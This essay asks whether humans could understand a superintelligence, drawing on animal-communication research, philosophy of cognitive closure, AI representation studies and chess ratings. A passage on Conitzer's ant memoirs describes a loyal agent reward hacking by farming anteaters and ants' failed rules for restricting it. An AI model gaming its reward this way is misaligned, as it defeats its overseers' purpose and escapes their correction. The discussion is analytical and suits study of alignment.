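Researchers have come closer to working out what calls mean with bonobos. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend published an analysis of 700 recordings of wild bonobos. For each recording, they noted about 300 details of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They inferred each call's meaning from the situations in which bonobos made it, then checked how the meanings of combined calls related to those of their parts. Four combinations seemed compositional. In three, one call appeared to modify the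 other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer".

The bonobo researchers judged meaning from the situation, much as people did with the dog, but they were much more careful and compared each call across many situations. Even so, a call that bonobos often make before traveling could mean "let's go", or it could express excitement they feel at those times. Playing the call to other bonobos could help show which, because a call that means "let's go" should get them moving.

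Recordings from captivity can't replace this kind of fieldwork. *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, points out that chimpanzees have a "hunt bark", which they may never have reason to use where there is nothing to hunt. The review treats decoding animal signals as future work.

"Code" may be a misleading word for animal signals. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* (2023) criticizes the assumption that one animal puts a message into a signal and another takes the same message out. A growl, for example, may make a rival back off without corresponding to any particular sentence. If many signals work like this, a complete dictionary of them might be impossible, however many recordings people collect.

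### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), the neurobiologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi set three conditions for AI to talk with an animal, as the fictional Doctor Dolittle does. The machine has to use the animal's own signals, without teaching it new ones, as ScienceAlert explains. It has to do so in many different situations, not only during courtship or danger. And the animal has to respond measurably, as it would to another member of its species.

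Kanzi's lexigrams and the dogs' word buttons fail the first condition, because people had to teach the animals to use them. The Yao call fails it too, because it is a human sound that honeyguides apparently have to learn. A mechanical bee that Axel Michelsen and colleagues described in 1989 comes closer. They reported that they could send real bees toward food by making the model perform the waggle dance, which bees use to direct each other to food. The bees didn't have to learn anything new, but the model could communicate only where to find food. People can therefore cooperate usefully with an animal without being able to hold a conversation with it.

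Yovel and Rechavi expect AI to have trouble meeting these conditions. A generative model can produce new whale clicks or bat calls, but it is very difficult to work out when an animal would use them. People will always be biased by their own *umwelt*, the world as their species perceives it. A bat that finds its way by echoes may react to something in a cave that a human observer doesn't notice. AI also tends to pick up accidental patterns. A model that seems to tell two groups of whales apart by their calls may actually be telling apart the engines of the two boats that recorded them. To catch such mistakes, researchers have to test the animals' responses in controlled experiments, which are difficult to run.

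The Earth Species Project uses AI to study animal communication. Its representative Zacarian told Nautilus that the technology would be "an assistive tool", like a microscope or telescope, and not a Rosetta Stone that works for every species.

People can outthink dogs, bats and bonobos at almost everything researchers have tested, yet they still misread dogs and can't translate bat calls. Greater intelligence isn't enough to understand a simpler mind. Understanding one also requires good records, a way to check guesses, and some idea of what the other creature notices. A superintelligence might get all of these much faster than biologists have, so it wouldn't necessarily have as much trouble understanding us as we have understanding animals.

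### What a language model has to go on

Today's language models also learn mostly by predicting text, most of which people wrote to be understood by other people. No one who studies animals has ever had a comparable record from them. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

People have no collection of animal signals comparable in size to the text used to train language models. The University of St Andrews' *The code breakers* notes that machine learning needs vast amounts of data, which makes it difficult to apply to animal signals. Scientific American's *How Scientists Are Using AI to Talk to Animals* describes one of the better-known efforts, in which Yovel and his colleagues used a voice-recognition program to match 15,000 bat sounds with what the bats were doing on video. Llama 3 was trained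 on about a billion tokens for every one of those sounds.

The human record is also much more informative than bat recordings, because people write down what they want, why they did something and how someone else misunderstood them. Bat recordings include no such explanations, so researchers have to supply them by watching the bats. An AI system that isn't sure what a person means can also ask, but Yovel can't ask a bat whether he has understood it.

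This doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would understand people. People leave much of what they take for granted out of their writing, and they often misdescribe their own motives. A model can also know a lot about people in general and still misjudge what one person wants, which was the reviewer's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. But anyone who argues that a superintelligence would find us as hard to understand as we find whales has to explain why all that text wouldn't help. The argument would be stronger for a system that had learned mostly in another way, such as by trial and error in simulations without people.

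## Whether some ideas lie beyond human minds

Even if a superintelligence learned to understand people from everything they have written, it might have ideas that no person could understand. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for cases where a kind of mind can never grasp some truths, whatever help it gets. The argument from the dog holds only if human minds are closed in this way.

### The case for closure

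The usual argument for human cognitive closure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every evolved mind has limits, because it evolved to deal with some problems and not others.
2. Rats and apes show what such limits look like, since there are true ideas that they can't form at all.
3. Human minds evolved too.
4. Therefore there are probably true ideas that humans can't form.

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) coined the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* A kind of mind is closed to a property, he writes, if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. Monkeys may be able to grasp properties that rats can't, and humans may be able to grasp properties that monkeys can't. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably can't form the idea of one.

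McGinn also imagines a mind that can only form ideas by copying what it has perceived. It could watch water boil but never think of molecules. It might still notice that boiling needed an explanation, and stay puzzled forever. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness, because some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences but we can't form the concept of it. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* recounts that he later called the link between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery".

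McGinn took the idea partly from Chomsky, who uses the prime-number maze to make the same point. Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which will always elude them. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports that Chomsky considers the existence of human limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. It also describes supporting arguments from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Pinker argues that natural selection would not have given our ancestors brainpower they didn't need. Fodor argues that the structure of any finite mind restricts what it can think.

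If Fodor is right, there would be things that even a superintelligence couldn't understand, and people might be able to understand some of them. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, he sums up McGinn's view that either we aren't smart enough to explain consciousness or we are "smart in the wrong way".

The first premise is safe but vague, because a mind's limits might only concern how fast it thinks or how much it remembers. The argument needs limits on which ideas a mind can form. Hardly anyone doubts that rats have such limits, though it is hard to prove that any particular lesson is beyond them. But it doesn't follow that humans have them too. Humans evolved from animals that couldn't write or do algebra, so they may also lack other limits that their ancestors had.

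We also can't tell from the argument which ideas are out of reach. McGinn admits that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". The philosopher John Locke thought that people would never understand what matter is really like, and McGinn says Locke now appears to have been wrong. McGinn compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some of those children will understand it as adults.

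In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that we may be unaware of some crucial concepts, as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. Nobody can test this today, because there is no puzzle to point to. But if a superintelligence kept producing results that nobody could explain, people would at least learn that there was something they didn't understand.

### Walls and swamps

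Boudry and his colleagues reply that philosophers such as McGinn conflate two different failures. With representational closure, people could never develop an accurate theory of some part of the world. With imaginative closure, they could have the theory but never grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one. Two of the three authors had already made this argument in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

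McGinn's evidence that we can't explain consciousness is largely that we get bewildered when we try. By that test, quantum mechanics would also be beyond human minds, but physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions even though it bewilders them.

Boudry and his colleagues also object that this debate usually concerns one brain working alone. Instruments detect ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, and computers run climate models that no scientist could work through in her head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how researchers discovered the Higgs boson, though together they do. Boudry and his colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and found a species that had only ever dealt with slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens might have concluded that these creatures could never understand curved space, but humans came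 to understand it with brains that have hardly changed since.

Tools can stretch the imagination too. Newton explained how a planet orbits the sun by asking readers to picture a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could use them to explain the atom. The comparison was wrong in important ways, but students still start with it and then learn where it fails. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, but experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before checking it. Boudry and his colleagues therefore expect the limit of human knowledge to feel like a swamp, not a wall. Each step may take more effort than the last, but people never have to stop.

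Boudry and his colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery has to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, could ever help. No one could meet that demand. But optimists haven't shown that tools will always be enough. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it records only the ideas people managed to have. Boudry and his colleagues accept that one day nobody may be able to make sense of some theories.

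This concession matters for people learning from a superintelligence. Suppose it gave us a formula with a billion terms that predicted earthquakes perfectly. We would have an accurate representation of earthquakes and could save many lives with it, but we wouldn't know why the ground moves when it does. The reply of Boudry and his colleagues gives us good reason to doubt that any part of the world is closed to science, but weaker reason to expect that people will understand everything science comes to contain. And even if people could understand something after 500 years of work, that wouldn't help someone who needs the answer this week.

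### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a much bolder claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues for universality, the claim that a mind able to form explanations can in principle understand anything that can be explained. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Some computers are universal. With enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
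2. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on inside a superintelligence.
3. Human brains are universal in this sense, at least with the help of paper or machines.
4. A superintelligence could therefore exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using tools.
5. If people with such tools still couldn't understand something, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch considers this no better than believing in the supernatural.
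6. So people can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch thinks universality tends to arrive in a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can express any number. He thinks humans made a similar jump in their ability to explain things, and other animals didn't. In his view there is no further jump to make, so, contrary to the argument from the dog, no mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's. Boudry and his colleagues suggest more cautiously that animal minds may be like adding machines, which have fixed limits, while human thought may be like a universal computer.

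Being able to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee being able to understand every explanation. Bostrom's person with endless scrap paper could have the first ability without the second, and so could a patient six-year-old who had learned a few rules for replacing one row of symbols with another. If she forgot a rule, she couldn't work out what it must have been.

Deutsch could answer that understanding is a kind of computation, so a universal computer can do that too. But the computer that understands might not be the person. If the six-year-old worked through every step of a superintelligence's thinking, the understanding would be somewhere in the marks on the paper, and she would still be puzzled. Universality shows that something built like a brain could run a program that understands, but not that a human being could come to understand by learning. Deutsch argues that people learn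 by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, and that nothing restricts which guesses they can reach. People have reached some strange ones, but McGinn and Fodor deny that every guess is within reach.

Some explanations might also be too long for one person to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, and so could not finish a ten-billion-word explanation. A team could divide it up, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

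Working memory, the handful of items a person can think about at once, may be an even tighter limit. Paper can store a thousand facts, but it doesn't help anyone see how they all affect each other. People get around this limit by bundling ideas together. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) describes how we replace a train of thought with one compact symbol and then build with those symbols. A mathematician can use the word "integral" without going back over everything it stands for. Bundling works when a subject can be divided into parts that don't affect one another much. If a thousand factors all interact, there may be no good way to divide them, and nobody knows how many important truths are like this.

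It is also unclear which humans Deutsch's claim covers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel remarks in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity. Either these people aren't universal, in which case a fairly small difference between brains can determine whether someone is universal, or they are universal and lack only speed and memory, though no existing tool would supply what they are missing.

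Deutsch can instead include future people with extra memory built into their brains. Such people might well understand a superintelligence, but adding the memory would be like Vinge's suggestion of rewiring the dog. The upgraded people might be no more able to explain what they had learned to an ordinary adult than a physicist is to explain physics to a toddler. Deutsch's argument gives some reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit to what humanity can understand, but it is little help in judging what a person alive today could learn from a superintelligence in the time available.

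### Lions, Saturnians and arithmetic

Two minds might also fail to understand each other because they have too few ideas in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand him. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) adapts the remark to say that if a superintelligence explained itself, we wouldn't understand it.

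Wittgenstein hardly argued for his claim that we could not understand a talking lion. Just before it, he says that a visitor to a country with very strange traditions may master the language and still not understand the people. The usual interpretation is that words get their meaning from the life around them, and lions live very differently from us. But lions also eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, so we would probably understand a lion that said it was hungry. A superintelligence might share less of our way of life than a lion does, though one trained on human writing would know far more about it.

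The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that no language could be wholly untranslatable. To treat noises as speech, we have to suppose that the speaker believes certain things and means to say them. But we can't work out beliefs as detailed as the ones people express in sentences without translating some of what the speaker says. So if we could translate none of the noises, we would have no grounds for calling them a language.

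Davidson considers the objection that a long enough chain of translators might lead to a language completely alien to ours. For example, we might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He replies that we would first have to know that the Saturnian was translating. We would have only the Saturnian's word for it, and might begin to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. Anyone who hopes to understand a superintelligence through a chain of simpler AI systems, each interpreting the next, would face the same doubt.

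Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out only a mind that we could recognize as speaking but couldn't translate at all. It doesn't rule out a superintelligence whose small talk we could follow but whose science we couldn't. Davidson was skeptical about partial failures too, because an interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things before their words make any sense. But Nagel's example is an ordinary partial failure. A person with a mental age of nine can chat with a physicist about lunch and agree with the physicist about most of the world, yet can't understand relativity. Davidson also says that he will neglect asymmetries, in which one side can translate the other but not the reverse, and an asymmetry is the main worry with a superintelligence.

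Minsky thought that intelligent aliens would share some of our ideas because those ideas are simple. He argued that any mind that solves problems has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent things, causes and goals. It would also find certain ideas early, because any alternative that does the same job is much more complicated. He called this sparseness, and arithmetic was his main example.

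Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

He also invites readers to change arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would have to be zero, and 4 plus 5 would be 3. Such systems exist in mathematics, but they don't work for counting sheep. Any mind that counts things will therefore probably use the same numbers we do, and people could start a conversation from there. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed a language called Lincos for this purpose. It begins with elementary mathematics and works up to social behavior.

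Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". A few thousand tiny machines are a small sample, and writing the rules in another form might have produced different simple behavior. He also assumed the aliens would want to cooperate. He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, and he conceded that communication might be impossible with minds that had evolved far beyond us. Even then, he hoped we might be able to talk with them about how they use space and time. His argument suggests that we would share some basic ideas with a superintelligence, but not that we could understand much beyond them.

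### Do AI models arrive at the same ideas?

Researchers can now partly test whether different minds converge, by looking inside AI models. A model turns each word or picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some learned from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that the models were all approaching the same representation of reality.

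*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of this similarity came from how it was measured. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, and some common measures give longer lists higher scores even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each have 400 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two with 80 layers each have 6,400.

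To measure how much similarity arises by chance, they shuffled the items, so that the first model's representation of a dog might be paired with the second model's representation of a bridge. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. After this correction, the trend toward a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared. Items that were close neighbors in one model still tended to be close neighbors in the other, but how close they were did not tend to match.

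Researchers still dispute whether the overall arrangement converges. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best match among many layers can itself make the trend vanish. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations rather than a shared grasp of reality.

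Models can also represent a question in similar ways but then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the models' representations scored 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones, where the models produced their answers. On science problems, the models were more alike when most of them got the answer wrong.

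Mathematics was the exception, with the models scoring 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. Their explanation is close to what Minsky predicted, but they proposed it after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test. A high score on their measure also doesn't show that two models have learned the same ideas. Models with random settings, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612.

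Comparisons with brains are similarly hard to interpret. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to sentences. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better researchers could use it to predict the brain's responses. But even some untrained models did fairly well. Gröger and colleagues cite later work showing that a model with many numbers to fit can match brain data without being much like a brain. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if brains and models are approaching the same picture of reality, larger models and models that learn from both text and pictures should match brains better.

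All these models also learned from material that people produced, often the same material. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped related concepts together, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. This would make sense if the models had mostly learned which words appear together in their shared training data. Such convergence gives some hope of understanding a superintelligence that develops from today's language models, but it is much weaker evidence about one that learned without human material.

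### Knowing what it is like

A person could know everything a bat thinks about insects and still not know what it is like to find them by echo. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, used this example to argue that physical descriptions leave out a side of experience. Imagining that we have webbed arms, fly around at dusk and hang upside down tells us only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does, as The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer what is it like to be a bat* puts his point.

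People rarely need this kind of knowledge to get along with another mind. A honey-hunter doesn't know what it is like to be a honeyguide, but he still finds bees with the bird's help. Someone born blind can't imagine seeing red, but she can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, discuss traffic lights and teach a class on optics. To teach, learn or cooperate, each mind needs to know enough about what the other believes and wants. Shared experience may make sympathy easier, but dogs and their owners have little of it and still become closely attached.

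Lessons about experience might be an exception. McGinn argues that we couldn't understand how a bat's brain produces its experiences without a concept of those experiences, and that we can't form that concept without having similar experiences ourselves. If he is right, and if a superintelligence had experiences very unlike ours, it couldn't fully explain them to us, though this wouldn't stop it from teaching us physics.

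### Accurate or understandable

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI would sometimes be impossible to understand even when it tried to explain itself. He claims that for some decisions, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

He gives the example of a mortgage lender whose AI weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. If an explanation lists all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns little. If it mentions only the two most important, it is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the result. A modern AI system can have billions of weights.

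Yampolskiy supports this with a fact about compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten ones and zeros but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every ten-digit string its own shorter version. He infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than a full description of the system that made them.

The fact is true of strings in general, but it doesn't show that the decisions we care about can't be shortened. The strings that resist compression are mostly random. An AI that makes good decisions in new situations has presumably found some regularity, and people can often describe a regularity briefly.

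An explanation of why a decision is right also doesn't have to describe how the machine reached it. In Yampolskiy's own chess example, a program can explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. A good player can follow that without knowing the program's billions of calculations. Some decisions may have no such short justification, but we can't tell which ones from the size of the machine.

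Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He predicts that people can't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another, and no one knows how to assign an IQ to a concept. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem, which implies that in any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements about numbers have no proof. A superintelligence that followed such rules couldn't prove those statements either, so the theorem gives it no advantage over us. Yampolskiy also grants that, given infinite time, people could in theory understand what such a machine does. To that extent he agrees with Deutsch, and they differ mainly over whether people would ever have enough time and good enough tools.

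"Completely accurate" is also an unusually strict standard. Yampolskiy points out that people can't explain exactly how they recognize a face. Doctors leave out most of the biochemistry when they tell patients why they should take a pill. Such explanations are useful because they keep what the listener needs to make a decision. His warning still matters when small details change the answer, as they might for the mortgage applicant.

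Yampolskiy compares people listening to a superintelligence to small children who ask where babies come from. Parents may say that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together, or they may say that a stork brings them. Both answers are easy to understand, but only the first is roughly true. It leaves out almost everything, yet the child can build on it later. A person who gets a simple explanation from a superintelligence would need some way to tell whether it was roughly true or made up.

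## How far the comparison with ants, chimpanzees and dogs holds

The argument from dogs assumes that a superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed dogs. Some people use ants instead, which makes the gap even larger. One way to test such a comparison is to assume it holds and work out what would follow.

### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He tells the story through short memoirs by these humans, who stand in for a superintelligence, while the ants stand in for us. He assumes the humans are loyal because he wants to know whether the ants could give them sensible instructions. The humans succeed if they do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

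In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters, which is all the help the ants could have thought to ask for. The humans care about nothing else, so they never develop a theory of disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they get great satisfaction from killing an anteater near a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals next to the ants one at a time to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before they kill it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. People can foresee the problem in the usual examples, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but Conitzer's ants couldn't have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one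 to them afterwards.

The ants might try to prevent this by restricting the humans. Several memoirs describe such rules during an outbreak of a deadly fungus. In one, the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognize. They can steer a sick ant away from the colony, but a rule strict enough to forbid anteater farms also forbids developing an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

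In the last memoir, humans have founded a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behavior. After some controversy, it has decided that ants would probably like a few of them to travel at close to the speed of light, so that those ants could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand spaceships would no longer be the same kind of creature. The council could instead maximize the ants' pleasure and minimize their pain, but it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

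These stories show that even a perfectly loyal superintelligence could be hard to instruct. However, much of the trouble comes from how little an ant can ask for. A person with an infection can ask a doctor to cure it without knowing what is causing it or how the drug works. She can also ask the doctor to explain any serious side effects first. Requests like these would be enough for the ants to deal with the fungus. They would fail only if the doctor couldn't explain the side effects in a way the patient could use, and the council would then face its original problem.

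Conitzer wonders why so many talented researchers work on methods that his memoirs suggest would fail, and suggests that they may have a less capable machine in mind. It might be only somewhat better than people, so a gifted person who studied one subject for a lifetime could almost keep up. It might be vastly better at a few things, such as engineering, or it might imitate people very well but understand little. It might know everything about the physical world except what it is like to be human, which people could perhaps help it with. Or it might be able to build a superintelligence without being one.

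He thinks a machine with a few extraordinary abilities is more realistic than one slightly better at everything. Humans appeared so recently that it would be surprising if they were already close to the highest possible intelligence.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people doubt that an advanced AI would trade with us, since we don't trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. The doubters assume instead that ants have nothing we want that we couldn't just take. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive pests off crops or carry glue to a crack that no hand can reach, and we can't force them to do this work.

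Grace estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and a colony that removes 1.5 kilograms in three weeks carries off about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the cafeteria's customers drop less than 50 grams of crumbs. The ants could then do the job for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

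A human cleaner would work for eight or nine minutes for $5, which might almost be enough time to clean a small floor, so the saving is smaller than it looks. But Grace may also have overestimated what the ants would cost. If the meat ants lived on the carcass alone, 70 grams a day would feed only about 35,000 of them, and at her rate they would cost less than 20 cents a day. Her argument holds as long as some of the work is worth more than the food, and she thinks ants would have a bigger advantage in pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers.

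She concludes that the comparison with ants fails because an AI can talk to us. A superintelligence might have many concepts we lack, but a useful deal needs very few. If people could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain.

One reply is that the ants' failure to communicate is itself a failure to think flexibly. Even if a machine could translate English into ant scents, ants probably couldn't accept a cleaning job, because they would have to take on an unfamiliar task for a later reward. Grace partly agrees. She says ants may lack the necessary concepts and the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. If so, ants are limited in what they can represent as well as in how they can communicate, and we might be too if a superintelligence made us an offer.

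But trade may not require much flexibility. If a mind like a dog's controlled the bodies of an ant colony, a trainer could probably teach it to clean floors without explaining why. People are far more flexible, because they can negotiate, keep promises and ask what an unfamiliar word means. A superintelligence could have projects that nobody understood and still find plenty of deals to offer us. Those deals might not be fair, though, as a dog never agrees to its training and its trainer decides what it learns.

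Grace's own, more serious reservation is that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. We could then negotiate with AI but would have little to offer it.

### Steps from zero to one

Chimpanzees are a harder comparison than ants because they are much more like us and still can't follow human science or politics. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that this kind of gap can't occur twice. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent complex ideas, and chimpanzees don't. Humans also improve on the technology of earlier generations, which in Vinding's view no other species does. He calls these steps from zero to one. Biologists, for example, went from no understanding of evolution to a detailed account of it, and later discoveries can refine that account but can't repeat that step.

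Vinding adds that these leaps came largely after humans had evolved. The first humans could probably have learned physics if someone had taught them. Culture built up the knowledge over thousands of years, so he thinks it is a mistake to credit the whole gap to better individual brains.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a 1998 mailing list post, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants. If that were so, he wrote, it would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. He argues that a mind that can think abstractly and knows a lot about minds in general can understand much about minds more capable than itself.

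Vinding also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam on an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer built around a star to use all its energy. Naam points out that we can already use physics to work out how much such a machine could compute before its star died, and how long it would have to wait for messages from another star. Because its resources would be finite, he expects different patterns of information inside it to compete, and evolutionary theory and game theory describe how competitors behave. Humans therefore already know some things about such a machine, whereas chimpanzees know nothing comparable about a university.

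However, this kind of knowledge is very general. Someone might know how much energy a chess player's brain uses, and that she wants to win, without being able to predict her next move. Similarly, we could learn little from Naam's calculations about a particular thought in the Matrioshka brain. But people could still use them to predict what such a machine might compete for and what it could never do, which is more than an ant can know about us.

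Vinding shows that humans have taken some very large steps, but the claim that the step to language can't be repeated doesn't rule out others. People can acquire language for the first time only once, but they might completely lack some other ability. A chimpanzee philosopher, for example, might notice that chimpanzees make tools and goldfish make none. She could correctly say that going from no tools to some tools happens only once, and still overlook language.

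Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing significant lies beyond what people can learn. He notes that after a century, physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics, though Boudry and his colleagues would call that a limit on imagination, not on knowledge. Deutsch would rule out any step beyond what people can understand.

The apes who grew up among people are further evidence that learning science depends on brains as well as culture. Kanzi and Panzee heard English and used human symbols every day, but neither came close to learning science. If the changes that separated human brains from those of chimpanzees made science possible for us, a further change in the design of a mind might make something else possible.

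### How much room chess leaves above us

Vinding uses chess to argue that people may be closer to the best possible performance than the animal comparisons suggest. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If a player's rating is D points lower than her opponent's, the standard formula for her expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

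A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a rating deficit of 700, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.75 percent. Over 100 games, the weaker player might draw three or four and lose the rest.

Vinding gives about 1.5 percent for this gap. The difference is mostly due to rounding. His actual figures are 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen's highest rating and an estimated 3,600 for the best possible machine, and this 718-point gap gives 1.6 percent. The table shows the formula's results for his other examples.

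| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference | Expected score of the weaker player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, rated 300 | Carlsen, 2,882 | 2,582 | One point in about 2.9 million games |
| Expert, rated 2,100 | Carlsen, 2,882 | 782 | 1.1 percent |
| Carlsen, 2,882 | Best possible machine, 3,600 | 718 | 1.6 percent |

Carlsen would therefore be slightly closer to perfect chess than to a typical expert, and much closer to it than to a beginner.

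Some rating lists already put the strongest versions of the chess program Stockfish a little above Vinding's ceiling of 3,600. But these lists rate programs by their games against one another, while Carlsen earned his rating against people. Elo ratings compare players within the same pool, so 3,600 on one list may not mean the same as 3,600 on another. The programs may have passed the ceiling, or the lists' ratings may be too high.

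The ceiling also depends on the game. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, in which case even a perfect machine can't beat someone who makes no serious mistakes. A careful eight-year-old can draw with any superintelligence at tic-tac-toe, but that doesn't mean the child is nearly as intelligent. Research in biology has no such limit, and Vinding grants that chess can't represent every task.

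Chess is no better for measuring how far people are above other animals. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that mice can't play it, and that the worst human players may play about as badly as possible.

### One scale or many

Vinding was criticizing a picture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had made popular. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a line representing intelligence, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end. The line continues far to the right. He puts the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts and at most minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain has a different design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged way off to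 the right.

If the two humans on Yudkowsky's line were almost next to each other, machines should have progressed quickly from one's level to the other's. The research group AI Impacts tested this in *The range of human intelligence* by looking at how long machines took to cross the human range. Chess programs took about forty years to get from a weak amateur's level to the world champion's. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range.

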